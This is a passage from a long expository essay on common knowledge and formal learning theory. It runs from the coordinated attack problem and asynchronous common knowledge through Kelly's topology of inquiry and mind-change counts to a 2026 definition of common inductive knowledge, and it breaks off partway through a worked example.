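So far, everyone has seen the evidence directly. People who have to rely on messages may be unable to establish common knowledge, even of a fact that one of them knows for certain. In a classic problem posed by the computer scientist Jim Gray in 1978, two divisions of an army camp on hilltops on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals can communicate only by a messenger, who needs an hour to cross the valley and may get lost or captured. How many messages do they need before they can attack?

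The hikers faced the same difficulty, and no number of confirmations could give them common knowledge. In *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, Halpern and Moses proved more generally that messages never create common knowledge of anything if they can fail.

Their argument starts from the fact that when P is common knowledge, each general knows that it is. So what one general has seen and heard determines whether P is common knowledge. Suppose that on some night the messenger delivers five messages, the last of them to the second general. The first general cannot tell this night from one on which the last message was lost. So if P is common knowledge on the night with five deliveries, it is also common knowledge on a night with at most four. Repeating this step shows that P is also common knowledge on a night with no deliveries. The five messages therefore give the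 generals no common knowledge that they would have lacked without them. Generals who share a clock can still have common knowledge of the time, because they get it from the clock rather than from messages.

By assumption, the generals do not attack on a night when no message gets through, so on that night they have no common knowledge of an attack. They therefore have none on any other night. Generals with a correct plan attack only when they have common knowledge that they are attacking, so they never attack.

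Halpern and Moses showed that even if the generals don't have to attack at the same time, no plan can guarantee that if one attacks, the other eventually will. But if messages are reliable enough, a plan can make it very likely that the second will join in.

No finite number of levels of knowledge is enough for the generals, but other tasks require only finitely many. In a puzzle that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, some diners have barbecue sauce on their faces, and each can see every face but her own. The cook announces that at least one person is messy, then rings a bell repeatedly until the messy diners have wiped their faces. If two are messy, each sees one messy face and expects that person to react to the first ring. When that doesn't happen, each realises that she must be messy too, and both wipe their faces at the second ring. In general, k messy diners need k rings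 and only k levels of knowledge that someone is messy.

### Messages that always arrive

Even reliable messages do not produce common knowledge if their timing is uncertain. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2023) discusses a message that is certain to arrive but may take either one or two units of time. Namachivayam's slides, *Topological Semantics for Asynchronous Common Knowledge*, present a version with minutes. Alice finds out whether P is true. If it is, she immediately sends Bob a message, which takes either one or two minutes to arrive. The message is undated, and they share no clock.

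Bob knows P as soon as he receives the message. Alice cannot be sure of this until two minutes after she sends it. Bob cannot tell how long the message took to arrive, so he has to wait one minute after receiving it to be sure that her two minutes have passed. Alice cannot be sure that he has finished waiting until three minutes after sending it, and so on. Each further round of "Alice knows that Bob knows" takes another minute, so they never reach all the levels.

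The slides also contain a quicker proof. Suppose that when the message takes one minute, P becomes common knowledge t minutes after Alice sends it. If the message takes two minutes instead, everything looks the same to Alice, so she must again know at t minutes that P is common knowledge. Bob sees the same things one minute later than before, so he must first know this at t + 1 minutes. This is impossible because common knowledge has to arise for both of them at the same moment.

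Yet Alice and Bob can coordinate easily. If she affirms P when she sends the message and he affirms it when he receives it, neither ever ends up affirming it alone. This conflict between what common knowledge requires and what people can do without it is known as the Halpern–Moses paradox. The paradox remains even when the uncertainty shrinks to milliseconds. Gonczarowski and Moses point out that, on the usual definition, small internet delays would prevent people in a video meeting from ever having common knowledge of anything new said in it.

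Halpern and Moses had already suggested two responses in 1990. One is to accept a weaker state in which everyone comes to know the fact within a short interval, knows that everyone does, and so on. The other is to treat nearly simultaneous events as simultaneous when the difference is harmless. *Common knowledge revisited*, a later attempt to resolve the paradox, also emphasises the choice of model.

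Gonczarowski and Moses change the definition. For each person, they choose an event that the person can recognise when it happens, such as sending the message for Alice and receiving it for Bob. Let E(P) mean that each of these events happens at some time, and that each person knows P whenever their event happens. P is common knowledge in the new sense when E(P), E(E(P)), E(E(E(P))) and so on are all true. When Alice sends the message, she knows that when Bob receives it, he will know that she knew P when she sent it, and so on. Namachivayam calls this asynchronous common knowledge.

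Let S be the fact that Alice sends the message at some time. If S is true, Alice knows S when she sends the message, and Bob will certainly receive it and know S then. So S implies E(S). This one implication establishes every level of the hierarchy, because it follows that E(S) implies E(E(S)), and so on. Since Alice sends the message only if P is true, they have common knowledge of P as well.

Gonczarowski and Moses proved that the sending and receipt of a message give common knowledge of its content if and only if, in every possible course of events, either both happen or neither does. They call this condition co-occurrence. The two events can be far apart in time, as in their example of a carrier pigeon that takes between seven and eight hours. The new definition solves the problem of timing but not that of reliability. Gray's generals do not meet the condition, because the first can send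 a message that the second never receives.

It also makes a practical difference. Suppose two generals want to attack at sundown and need an hour to prepare. Around noon, one of them learns that conditions are good and sends an emissary, who is certain to arrive but takes between one and two hours. Neither general has an accurate clock. They would not have common knowledge in the usual sense until sundown, when it is too late to prepare. With asynchronous common knowledge, the first general can start preparing when the emissary leaves, and the second when the emissary arrives.

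Gonczarowski and Moses also proved a version of Aumann's theorem for their definition. It still requires a common prior, and it covers only propositions whose truth does not change over time, because agreement can fail for others. For example, if Alice writes on a rainy Monday and Bob reads her message on a sunny Tuesday, they can have common knowledge that she is certain "it is raining today" is true and he is certain it is false.

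Asynchronous common knowledge again involves something like Lewis's witness. Namachivayam's slides treat the sending and the receipt as a pair of witnesses, one for each person. But Alice and Bob still know P only because their evidence entails it, so differences in their inductive standards do not affect the result.

### Lederman's scepticism

Doubts about other people can come from perception as well as timing. In Lederman's sailboat case, Roman and Columba each have small doubts about how tall the 300 cm mast looks to the other, and these doubts add up along a chain. *Uncommon Knowledge* (Lederman 2017) bases the size of each step on the assumption that people can tell which of two masts is taller 80 per cent of the time when the heights differ by 3 per cent. At 3 per cent a step, the height falls below 100 cm after 37 steps, so the players lack the 38th level of knowledge that the mast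 is taller than 100 cm.

The argument requires only that Roman be unsure how the mast looks to Columba, and he can be certain how it looks to himself. Lederman extends the argument beyond heights by varying shape and colour in small steps. He argues that the players do not even have common knowledge that they are looking at a boat, since for all they commonly know it is a piece of canvas on a pole. Similar steps lead from Roman's appearance to that of a rock. Since rocks know nothing, the players do not have common knowledge that Roman knows anything, and therefore have no common knowledge at all. Asynchronous common knowledge would not help them, because they are uncertain about how things look rather than when they see them.

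Roman and Columba are ideal reasoners, so limited reasoning ability cannot explain their lack of common knowledge. Lederman therefore concludes that ordinary people do not have even an approximation to common knowledge, if an approximation means a state that would become common knowledge in ideal reasoners. The argument does not rule out four or five levels of knowledge.

Common p-belief is another candidate for approximating common knowledge. People have common p-belief in P when each gives P a probability of at least p, each gives a probability of at least p to everyone's doing so, and so on. It offers a way out of the electronic mail game, a puzzle the economist Ariel Rubinstein presented in 1989. Two players can each join a venture or stay out. If conditions are good and both join, each gains 1. Otherwise, anyone who joins loses 2. Good and bad conditions are equally likely, and only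 one player observes which hold. If conditions are good, that player's computer notifies the other's, and the two computers confirm each other's messages until one is lost. If the players are commonly certain that they are both rational, they should never join, however many messages arrive.

Many people find this hard to believe. Lederman argues in a survey article on common knowledge that we could take the game as evidence against the assumption of common certainty. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet showed in 1989 that players with only common p-belief about the game and each other's rationality can join after finitely many messages, for suitable values of p. Lederman objects that the main results in favour of common p-belief themselves assume common certainty about things like the payoffs and the players' priors, and that an argument like the one about the mast casts doubt on this assumption too.

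Lederman argues that to coordinate with Columba, Roman only needs to know that she will press her button, which he can learn from experience. People usually do their part when an outcome is obviously best for everyone and they can see that the others are paying attention. The canteen experiments by Bolander and colleagues fit this account, though players' penalties show that such habits can fail when it matters what people know about each other's knowledge. The philosopher Daniel Greco argues that people must have common knowledge because the social sciences use it to explain their behavior. Lederman replies that models based on common knowledge are not well supported by experience, and that they are popular because they lead to elegant results.

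Lederman admits that his argument does not prove that people never have common knowledge. It assumes that the players have learned together how often eyesight errs and by how much, and ordinary people rarely have. But their not having learned this is a weak defence of common knowledge, because it would mean that Roman and Columba had common knowledge until someone taught them about eyesight.

Bozdag and Roy give the best reply, that the players still have common knowledge in Lewis's sense. Lederman holds that his premises are just as plausible for justified belief as for knowledge, so the dispute is about the first step of his argument. The question is whether Roman, if the mast looks 300 cm tall to him, has reason to believe that it does not look 3 per cent shorter to Columba. Lederman would say he does not, since people misjudge a difference of that size one time in five. In Bozdag and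 Roy's model he does, because he may rely on the height he finds most plausible, so Lederman's chain of reasoning cannot start.

Their reply therefore works only if Roman may draw conclusions that his evidence does not entail, and if he has reason to think that Columba will draw them too. Aumann's partitions cannot represent such conclusions, and assuming a common prior would mean assuming that the players' standards match. To study what happens when their standards differ, we need a theory of learners who draw conclusions that go beyond their evidence and may have to change their minds.

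## Learning that may change its mind: from Putnam in 1965 to Kelly's topology of inquiry

In 1965 the philosopher Hilary Putnam asked what a computer could decide if it could change its answers. Normally, a program decides a question only if it stops and gives the right answer. Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no program can decide in this sense whether an arbitrary program will ever halt. But a machine can print "no", run that program, and print "yes" if the program halts. Its last answer is always right, and it changes its answer at most once.

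Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, called a property of numbers a trial-and-error predicate if some machine can test any number for it, changing its answer finitely many times and ending with the correct one. The property is a k-trial predicate if the machine never needs more than k changes for any number. Putnam proved that a property is k-trial for some k exactly when we can build it with "and", "or" and "not" from properties that, like halting, a program can confirm whenever they hold. Machines can decide more properties when there is no fixed limit on changes. Someone who always trusts the latest answer makes finitely many mistakes and is right from then on, but Putnam noted that "we are never sure that we have the correct answer".

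Two years later E. Mark Gold applied a similar idea to learning a language. In his model, a learner hears sentences of an unknown language one at a time and guesses after each which language it is. The learner identifies the language in the limit if its guesses eventually settle on the right one. Success depends on which languages are possible. Suppose language 1 contains only the sentence "ha", language 2 contains "ha" and "haha", and so on, and one further language contains every such sentence. No learner can identify all of these. A speaker can repeat "ha" until the learner guesses language 1, as it must if it can identify that language, then alternate "ha" and "haha" until it guesses language 2, and continue forever. The speaker then uses every sentence of the infinite language, and the learner never stops changing its guess.

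### Evidence and open sets

In *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* (1996), the philosopher Kevin Kelly used topology, the branch of mathematics that studies limits and nearness, to describe which questions a learner can settle from evidence. Suppose a learner watches an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time. A possible world is now a complete infinite sequence. After the learner sees 0, 0, 1, its evidence is the set of all sequences that begin 001. We can record the laboratory's tank as such a sequence, writing 0 for each day without a decay and 1 for each day with one. The hypothesis that decays never happen is then "no 1s".

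The learner's information basis is the collection of all pieces of evidence it might ever receive. Namachivayam requires two things of it:

1. In every world, the learner receives some piece of evidence.
2. If the learner receives two pieces of evidence in some world, it also receives, in that world, a piece of evidence that entails both.

The first condition is easy to meet, because evidence that rules out nothing also counts. The second requires evidence to accumulate. It would fail for a laboratory with a single sample that it could either burn or dissolve, since it could get either result but not both. *ToL*, a set of notes from a course Kelly taught, explains that the condition excludes experiments in which seeing one result makes another impossible to see. The digits meet the second condition because any two pieces of evidence about the same sequence are beginnings of that sequence,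 and the longer one entails the shorter.

A basis for a topology must meet the same two conditions, so the pieces of evidence generate a topology. Its open sets are the empty set and all unions of pieces of evidence. For example, "at least one 1" is open because it is the union of "the sequence begins with 1", "the sequence begins with 01", "the sequence begins with 001" and so on.

The open sets are exactly the verifiable propositions, those that the evidence eventually entails in every world where they are true. If W is open and true, the actual world lies in one of the pieces of evidence that make up W. The learner eventually receives evidence at least that strong, which entails W. Conversely, if W is verifiable, each world in W belongs to a piece of evidence that entails W. W is the union of these pieces, so it is open.

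A proposition is refutable if the evidence eventually rules it out wherever it is false. Its negation is then verifiable, so the refutable propositions are the complements of open sets, or closed sets. "No 1s" is closed because a single 1 refutes it, but it is not open because no finite number of 0s entails that no 1 will follow. Schulte and Juhl (1996), in *Epistemology, Reliable Inquiry and Topology*, trace this point to Sextus Empiricus, who argued in the second century that reviewing only some cases can never establish a general claim and that reviewing all of them is impossible.

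Some propositions are both open and closed, such as "the third digit is 1", which the learner can settle by waiting for the third digit. Others, such as "exactly two 1s", are neither. This proposition is not open, because a third 1 could always follow. It is not closed either, because it is false of the sequence with no 1s, but no finite run of 0s refutes it.

The rules for combining open sets also make sense as rules about evidence. A union of verifiable propositions is verifiable, even if there are infinitely many, because verifying any one of them is enough. An intersection is guaranteed to be verifiable only if it combines finitely many verifiable propositions. The learner can verify each proposition of the form "the nth digit is 0", but it can never finish verifying all of them.

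The learner's evidence determines which propositions are open. For a second learner that sees only every other digit, "at least one 1" is not open, since all the 1s may fall in the places it never sees. Learners with different instruments can therefore have different topologies.

### Counting changes of mind

A decision method for a proposition W assigns Yes or No to every piece of evidence the learner might have. The method switches when stronger evidence changes its answer. It has at most n switches after saying Yes if, once it has said Yes, no further evidence can make it change its answer more than n times. A method with such a limit settles on an answer in every world, since otherwise it would switch forever. The learner can limit decide W in n switches after saying Yes if some method with this limit settles on Yes wherever W is true and on No everywhere else.

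To decide "at least one 1", the learner can say No until a 1 appears and Yes from then on, so it never has to withdraw the Yes. For "no 1s", it can say Yes from the start and switch to No at the first 1. For "exactly two 1s", it can say No at the start, Yes at the second 1 and No at the third, so it again switches at most once after saying Yes. For "none or exactly two", it says Yes at the start, No at the first 1, Yes at the second and No at the third, so it may have to switch three times.

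No method can manage "none or exactly two" with fewer. Suppose an opponent chooses the digits. It supplies 0s until the learner says Yes, which the learner must eventually do, or it would be wrong about the sequence with no 1s. The opponent then supplies a 1, followed by 0s until the learner says No, then a second 1 and 0s until the learner says Yes, and finally a third 1 and 0s until the learner says No.

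These counts match how we can build each proposition from open sets. Let Aₖ be "at least k 1s". Every Aₖ is open, A₀ is true in every world, and each set in the series contains the next. X − Y is the set of worlds in X but not in Y.

| Proposition | Built from open sets | Switches needed after Yes |
|---|---|---|
| At least one 1 | A₁ | 0 |
| No 1s | A₀ − A₁ | 1 |
| Exactly two 1s | A₂ − A₃ | 1 |
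| None or exactly two 1s | A₀ − (A₁ − (A₂ − A₃)) | 3 |

The expressions in the middle column are nested differences. A proposition is n-open if it is the nested difference of n open sets, each of which contains the next. So "at least one 1" is 1-open, which is the same as open, "no 1s" and "exactly two 1s" are 2-open, and "none or exactly two" is 4-open. A world belongs to a nested difference exactly when it belongs to an odd number of the sets. For example, a sequence with exactly two 1s belongs to three sets, A₀, A₁ and A₂, but not to A₃, so "none or exactly two" is true of it.

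Namachivayam proves the general theorem that a learner can decide a proposition in the limit, switching its answer at most n times after its first Yes, exactly when the proposition is an (n+1)-open set in the learner's topology.

First, suppose that W is the nested difference of n+1 open sets, each containing the next. Whenever new evidence arrives, let the learner count how many of these sets its evidence entails, and say Yes if the number is odd and No if it is even. The number never falls, because stronger evidence entails everything that weaker evidence did. It is at least 1 when the learner first says Yes, it rises at every switch, and it cannot exceed n+1. So the learner switches at most n times after its first Yes.

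This method also settles on the right answer. Suppose the actual world belongs to exactly m of the sets. Because these m sets are open, the evidence eventually entails all of them. It never entails the others, because the evidence is always true and they are false in the actual world. The count therefore stops at m, and the learner settles on Yes exactly when m is odd, which is when W is true.

For the other direction, suppose that a method limit decides W in n switches after saying Yes. We build the open sets from its answers. Let U₁ be the union of the pieces of evidence on which the method says Yes. Let U₂ be the union of those on which it says No after having said Yes on weaker evidence. Let U₃ be the union of those on which it has returned to Yes after such a No, and so on. Each set is open because it is a union of pieces of evidence, and each contains the next. The series ends by Uₙ₊₁,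 because a world in Uₙ₊₂ would require n+1 switches after a Yes.

Now take a world that belongs to exactly m of these sets. If m is 0, the method never says Yes there. Otherwise, some evidence in that world leads the method to give the m-th answer in the series Yes, No, Yes, and so on. The method cannot switch again in that world, since the world would then belong to one more set. So it settles on Yes exactly when m is odd. It settles on Yes in exactly the worlds in W, so W is the nested difference of these sets.

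### Questions without a limit on switches

"Finitely many 1s" is not n-open for any n. Schulte and Juhl discuss it as the question of whether there are only finitely many kinds of elementary particle, where each year's report is 1 if a new kind is discovered and 0 if not. They imagine a demon that controls the reports. It announces new particles until the scientist concludes that there are infinitely many, then announces none until the scientist concludes that there are finitely many, and starts again. If the scientist ever stops switching, the demon keeps doing whatever it is doing, and the scientist's final answer is wrong. So no method can decide the question in the limit, even with an unlimited number of switches.

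Yet "finitely many 1s" is the union of "no 1s", "exactly one 1", "exactly two 1s" and so on, each of which needs only one switch after Yes. The rule that unions of verifiable propositions are verifiable does not extend to propositions that need a switch. But a learner can affirm one of the narrower propositions, such as "exactly two 1s", and infer that there are finitely many.

The learner can also do half of what limit deciding requires. If it says Yes after every 0 and No after every 1, it will settle on Yes when there are finitely many 1s and will never settle on Yes when there are infinitely many. Learning theorists call this verifying a proposition in the limit. Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets (2016), in *On the Solvability of Inductive Problems*, proved that a proposition can be verified in the limit exactly when it is a union of countably many locally closed sets, each the overlap of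 an open set and a closed one. The locally closed sets are the same as the 2-open sets, so every proposition a learner can verify in the limit is a countable union of propositions that need at most one switch after Yes.

Their paper also covers questions with more than two answers. A question divides the possible worlds into answers, and a learner solves it by eventually settling on the true answer in every world. If only countably many observations are possible, a question is solvable exactly when it has countably many answers and each is a countable union of locally closed sets. "Are there finitely many 1s?" is not solvable because the answer "infinitely many 1s" is not such a union.

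Baltag and colleagues also proved that one kind of learner can solve every solvable question. This learner ranks the worlds by plausibility in advance and believes whatever is true in all the most plausible worlds that its evidence leaves open. If there is no most plausible world, it believes whatever is true in all sufficiently plausible ones. It may need a finer ranking than the question suggests, as they show with a counterexample they credit to Konstantin Genin.

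Similarly, suppose a learner observing our digits knows that there are at most two 1s and wants to know whether there is exactly one. If it considers "none or exactly two" more plausible than "exactly one", it will keep believing this after a single 1, even if no more come. If it ranks the answers the other way round, it will be wrong about the sequence with no 1s. It succeeds if it ranks "none" as most plausible, then "exactly one", then "exactly two". For some questions, the ranking must also include an endless series of ever more plausible worlds, and the learner's beliefs, taken all together, may then contradict each other. Baltag and colleagues regard this as a drawback that must be accepted in order to solve every solvable question.

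### Evidence from random samples

So far, each digit has ruled out some worlds, but random samples usually rule out none. A fair coin can come up heads a thousand times in a row, so no number of tosses logically excludes any bias strictly between 0 and 1. Genin and Kelly (2017), in *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability*, therefore allow a small chance of error. They call a statistical hypothesis verifiable if, for any limit we set on the chance of error, there is a series of tests that meets two conditions. When the hypothesis is false, the chance of affirming it stays within that limit at every sample size. When it is true, the chance of affirming it approaches 1 as the sample grows.

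They proved, under mild assumptions about the possible samples, that the hypotheses verifiable in this way are exactly the open sets of a standard topology on probability distributions. In this topology, two coins are close if their biases are close. "The bias is between 0.4 and 0.6" is open and so verifiable. "The bias is exactly 0.5" is refutable but not verifiable, because a coin can be arbitrarily close to fair without being fair. But if we know that the bias is either 0.5 or 0.9, as the two coin observers in the last section did, both hypotheses are verifiable. The topology of a statistical question therefore depends on which alternatives the learner considers possible.

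### Ockham's razor

Kelly used changes of mind to explain why scientists should prefer simple theories. Suppose a learner has seen only 0s. If it guesses that a 1 will come and keeps seeing 0s, it must eventually switch to guessing that no 1 will come, or it will be wrong if none ever does. But a 1 may then appear and force it to switch back. A learner that guesses "no 1s" from the beginning has to change its mind at most once. Kelly compares the two learners to drivers who reach the same town, one by a straight highway and the other by back roads with needless turns.

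This argument for Ockham's razor needs a definition of simplicity, but it does not assume that the world is simple or that "no 1s" is likely to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) describes a definition based on which hypotheses the evidence can verify. Hypotheses that some evidence would verify get rank 0. Once these are removed, the hypotheses that the evidence could then verify get rank 1, and so on. Higher ranks are simpler. If we know that there are at most two 1s, "exactly two" has rank 0, "exactly one" has rank 1 and "none" has rank 2. The highest rank is also the number of mind changes that the best method may need. A method that achieves this minimum adopts a hypothesis only if it is the uniquely simplest one that fits the evidence.

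The argument bears on Goodman's problem about emeralds. Suppose that either all emeralds are green, or all are green up to some date and blue afterwards. A learner who guesses "all green" will change its mind at most once, on seeing the first blue emerald. A learner who predicts blue from next week may change its mind twice, first to "all green" when next week's emeralds turn out to be green, and again if a blue one turns up later. The number of changes is the same whether we describe emeralds as green or grue, because it depends only on which worlds the evidence leaves open. Sugden justified the familiar generalisation by what people find salient, whereas this argument works even for a learner with no sense of salience.

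But it does rely on an assumption about which worlds are possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that for some other sets of possibilities, the aim of avoiding mind changes favours "grue". The result also depends on which mind changes we count. In 2015 Genin and Kelly proposed that the most serious are regressive ones, in which a learner gives up a true hypothesis for a false one. If all emeralds are green, a learner who keeps postponing the date from which it predicts blue emeralds is only exchanging one false hypothesis for another. Avoiding regressive changes therefore does not rule out grue.

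Namachivayam adopts the norm against unnecessary mind changes as an alternative to Bayesian updating, which the two coin observers used. Suppose a Bayesian gives "no 1s" a prior probability of 1 per cent and otherwise expects each digit to be 0 or 1 with equal chance. Each 0 doubles the odds in favour of "no 1s", so the probability passes 99 per cent at the fourteenth 0. If the Bayesian says No until that point and Yes from then on, it may have to switch twice, to Yes at the fourteenth 0 and back to No at the first 1. The efficient learner says Yes before seeing any digits and switches at most once.

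That Yes looks reckless to a Bayesian. The efficient learner chooses it because it can reach the truth from there with the fewest changes in the worst case, not because it considers "no 1s" probable. Which policy is better depends on the learner's goal. Someone about to bet on the next digit should care about probabilities, while someone who can make only a few retractions has reason to count them. The conflict is smaller if holding back doesn't count as saying No, since the Bayesian can then wait for fourteen 0s without using up a switch.

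A Bayesian can also be reliable in the limit. According to Schulte and Juhl, if only two observations are possible at each stage, a Bayesian with a prior suited to the hypothesis can decide any hypothesis in the limit that some other method can. But a Bayesian who gives "no 1s" zero probability will never come to believe it, even if it is true, like the coin observer who ruled out the biased coin. The results on merging opinions in the last section leave out worlds where a hypothesis with zero prior probability is true, whereas deciding in the limit requires success in every possible world.

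### No deadline and no signal

A method that succeeds in the limit can behave absurdly for any finite time first. It could predict that a 1 is certain to come throughout the first million 0s and only then begin to generalise sensibly. The philosopher Wesley Salmon raised this objection to the whole approach. Learning theorists reply that success in the limit is only one of the learner's aims, and that avoiding mind changes restricts its predictions from the start. An efficient learner cannot keep predicting that a 1 will come through a million 0s, because it would then risk an extra mind change.

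This answers the complaint about absurd behaviour, but it still sets no deadline for the learner to be right. If the first 1 is the millionth digit, even the efficient learner will have been wrong 999,999 times. Schulte and Juhl explain that when only finitely many observations are possible at each stage, a fixed deadline exists for exactly those propositions that the learner can decide with certainty, whether they are true or false. If a proposition had no deadline, arbitrarily long sequences of digits would leave it undecided. Since each digit can be only 0 or 1, at least one infinite sequence would then leave it undecided for ever. So whenever a learner watching these digits needs induction, no deadline exists.

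The learner also cannot tell that it has reached the truth by induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes William James's remark that "no bell tolls" when science finds the right answer. We can prove this for any correct method. Suppose that some evidence let the learner be certain that it had settled on Yes. Its method would then settle on Yes in every world consistent with that evidence. But a correct method settles on Yes only where W is true, so W would be true in all those worlds. The learner can therefore be certain that it has settled on Yes only when the evidence entails W.

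A learner can reach that point by running out of switches. A learner deciding whether there are exactly two 1s knows at the third 1 that its No is final. After the second 1, it may already have settled on Yes for good, but it has no way to find out.

Other people are in the same position. The learner settles on Yes in exactly the worlds where W is true, so anyone who knows its method must be able to verify W in order to verify that it will settle on Yes.

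## Joining Lewis to learning theory, 2026: inductive reasons, indication and common inductive knowledge

A learner has to use induction to work out what another learner will conclude about an inductive question, so a theory of common knowledge among such learners needs to apply their inductive standards at every level of the hierarchy. Cranefield and colleagues point out that neither Lewis nor Cubitt and Sugden specified exactly when one thing indicates another. Namachivayam specifies this in terms of evidence and changes of mind.

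The theory splits Lewis's "reason to believe" in two. A learner has inductive reason to believe W when, given her evidence and the number of switches she accepts, she may start an inquiry into W by saying Yes. She has W as deductive reason to believe P when, in addition, W and that evidence together entail P. All the risk lies in the first step. (The version that Namachivayam submitted on 6 February 2026 uses "reason simpliciter" for the first kind.)

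### An account that dips

Suppose Bob watches Alice's account, which serves as collateral for a loan. Let P be the proposition that from some point on the account will always hold enough money. A dip is a fall below the required amount followed by a recovery. The account starts with enough and will in fact dip only once. Bob's switching tolerance is 5.

Bob cannot limit decide P, however many switches he accepts, for the same reason that no learner can decide "finitely many 1s".

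But Bob can decide a stronger proposition, W, that the account dips at most twice and otherwise always holds enough. He says Yes while there is enough money and No while there is too little, and after a third fall he says No for good. In the worst case his answers run Yes, No, Yes, No, Yes, No, which takes exactly five switches. With a single dip, they go as follows:

| Bob's evidence | His answer about W | Switches that could still follow |
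|---|---|---|
| Enough money so far | Yes | 5 |
| One fall, no recovery yet | No | 4 |
| One fall and a recovery | Yes | 3 |

The account never falls again, so Bob settles on Yes. W is true and entails P, so he knows P, although he could never have decided P directly.

### The definitions

Let nᵢ be the switching tolerance of learner i, and let E be a piece of evidence. W ∩ E is the set of worlds in E where W is true. A set is k-closed within E if the rest of E is k-open. Only the empty set is 0-open, so only E itself is 0-closed within E, and no set is (−1)-open. The first definition is:

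Yesᵢ(W | E) holds if, for some k ≤ nᵢ, W ∩ E is k-closed within E but not (k − 1)-open.

In other words, from E onwards the learner can decide W by starting with Yes and switching at most k times, and she could not do so with fewer than k switches if she started with No. For Bob and W, k is 5 at the beginning and 3 after the recovery. A deductive learner has a tolerance of 0, so for her Yesᵢ(W | E) holds only if E entails W.

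Rᵢ(W) = the worlds where i receives some evidence E such that Yesᵢ(W | E) holds.

These are the worlds where i has inductive reason to believe W. Bob has this reason in every world, even those where W is false, because he has it before the first fall.

Iᵢ(W, P) = the worlds where, for every E that i receives, if Yesᵢ(W | E) holds then W ∩ E entails P.

These are the worlds where W indicates P to i, meaning that any evidence that gives her inductive reason to believe W establishes P once she adds W to it.

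Bᵢ(W, P) = Rᵢ(W) ∩ Iᵢ(W, P).

Here i has W as deductive reason to believe P. This does not guarantee that P is true. If the account went on falling and recovering for ever, Bob would still have W as deductive reason to believe P, and both would be false. The next definition therefore adds truth:

Sᵢ(P) = the worlds that belong to some W for which i has W as deductive reason to believe P.

In these worlds i has "some true reason to believe" P, or can inductively know P. P must be true, because the actual world belongs to both W and E, which together entail P. The reason also lasts, because even if i could not decide W from the start, she can decide W ∩ E within her tolerance, and she will settle on Yes because W ∩ E is true.

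These definitions conflict with two axioms that Cubitt and Sugden proposed in *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention*. Under their first axiom, anyone who has reason to believe W, and to whom W indicates P, has reason to believe P. Bob has inductive reason to believe W, and W indicates P to him, but he never has inductive reason to believe P, because he cannot decide it. He does have inductive reason to believe "W and P", since it is true in exactly the same worlds as W.

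Their axiom for chaining indications also fails. No evidence gives Bob inductive reason to believe P, so by definition P trivially indicates everything to him, including contradictions. W indicates P to him but does not indicate contradictions. Namachivayam keeps the weaker rule that if W indicates P, and "W and P" indicates Q, then W indicates Q.

### From one witness to every level

Namachivayam's account of how a witness generates common inductive knowledge starts from an infinite list modelled on Lewis's conditions:

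1. Everyone has inductive reason to believe W.
2. W indicates P to everyone.
3. W indicates to everyone that lines 1 and 2 are true.
4. W indicates to everyone that lines 1 and 3 are true.

The list continues in the same way. A second list uses only deductive reasons:

- (a) Everyone has W as deductive reason to believe P.
- (b) Everyone has W as deductive reason to believe (a).
- (c) Everyone has W as deductive reason to believe (b).

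This list also continues without end, and it is equivalent to the first. Someone has W as deductive reason to believe something exactly when they have inductive reason to believe W and W indicates that thing to them. So lines 1 and 2 amount to (a). Line 3 means that W indicates (a) to everyone, so lines 1 and 3 amount to (b). Line 4 means that W indicates (b) to everyone, so lines 1 and 4 amount to (c). Every later line works the same way. G(W, P) is the set of worlds where all the lines are true, that is, where W generates common inductive knowledge of P.

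A proposition Q entails the whole list if it entails both that everyone has W as deductive reason to believe P and that everyone has W as deductive reason to believe Q, so nobody has to check the lines one by one. The standard logic of common knowledge has an induction rule of the same form.

Lewis had only three conditions, and he needed the premise about shared standards to derive the higher levels from them. Namachivayam puts the levels into the definition instead. Each line of the definition is a set of worlds, which we can work out from the learners' information bases and tolerances. W indicates to Alice that Bob has W as deductive reason to believe P exactly when he has that reason in every world that W and her evidence leave open. Alice does not have to suppose that Bob generalises as she does, and she may, for example, accept one switch while he accepts five.

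Lewis assumed that people have reason to think their standards match. Namachivayam lets the standards differ but still assumes that everyone knows what they are. Each of Namachivayam's models gives each learner an information basis and a tolerance that are the same in every possible world. There is no world in which Bob accepts four switches rather than five, so Alice cannot be uncertain or mistaken about his tolerance. The models therefore cannot represent Ann's earlier mistake of thinking that Ben ignores spoken promises.

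### Different reasons for different people

On Lewis's definition, P is common knowledge only if a single true W generates it for everyone. Namachivayam accepts that such a W is sufficient but denies that it is necessary. The infinitely many levels that Lewis wanted to derive from W don't require everyone to have the same reason, or one person to have the same reason at every level. Alice's reason may differ from Bob's, and her own reasons at the first and second levels may differ.

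We might then define common inductive knowledge by the list itself, asking for some true reason at each level. The trouble is that a learner can have a true reason to believe each of infinitely many propositions without having one to believe them all. Suppose Bob has no clock and sees only a counter of the particle decays so far. If the decays never stop, he will have a true reason to believe "at least one", "at least two" and every later proposition in the series. But he can never have a true reason to believe that there are infinitely many. If he affirmed this at some reading and the counter stopped there, no evidence would ever correct him. (With finitely many propositions the problem does not arise, because Namachivayam proves that true reasons for two propositions always yield a true reason for both together.)

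So even if every line of the list were true, people might be unable to know that the whole list was true. Namachivayam therefore defines common inductive knowledge of P as the weakest proposition that entails P and that everyone can inductively know if it is true. "Weakest" means true in as many worlds as possible. In symbols, C(P) is the largest set of worlds X such that

X = P ∩ S₁(X) ∩ S₂(X) ∩ … ,

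with one S for each learner. A set that satisfies this equation is a fixed point, because putting it into the right-hand side gives the same set back.

A small case shows how to find the largest one. Suppose a network of pipes has between zero and four leaks. Alice has three warning lamps: one lights up if there is at least one leak, another if there are at least two, and the third if there are at least four. Bob has two lamps, one for at least two leaks and one for at least three. A lamp may take any length of time to light up, so a dark lamp never proves anything. Alice and Bob each accept one switch. Let P be "at most three leaks".

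Neither can ever deduce P. By induction, each can come to know which of their own lamps will ever light up, but nothing more precise. Alice can therefore distinguish no leaks, one leak, two or three leaks, and four leaks. Bob can distinguish at most one leak, exactly two, and three or four. We start with the worlds where P is true and repeatedly remove those where somebody cannot inductively know that the actual world is among the ones left:

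| Round | Leaks in the remaining worlds | Reason for the removal |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 1, 2, 3 | P is false with 4 |
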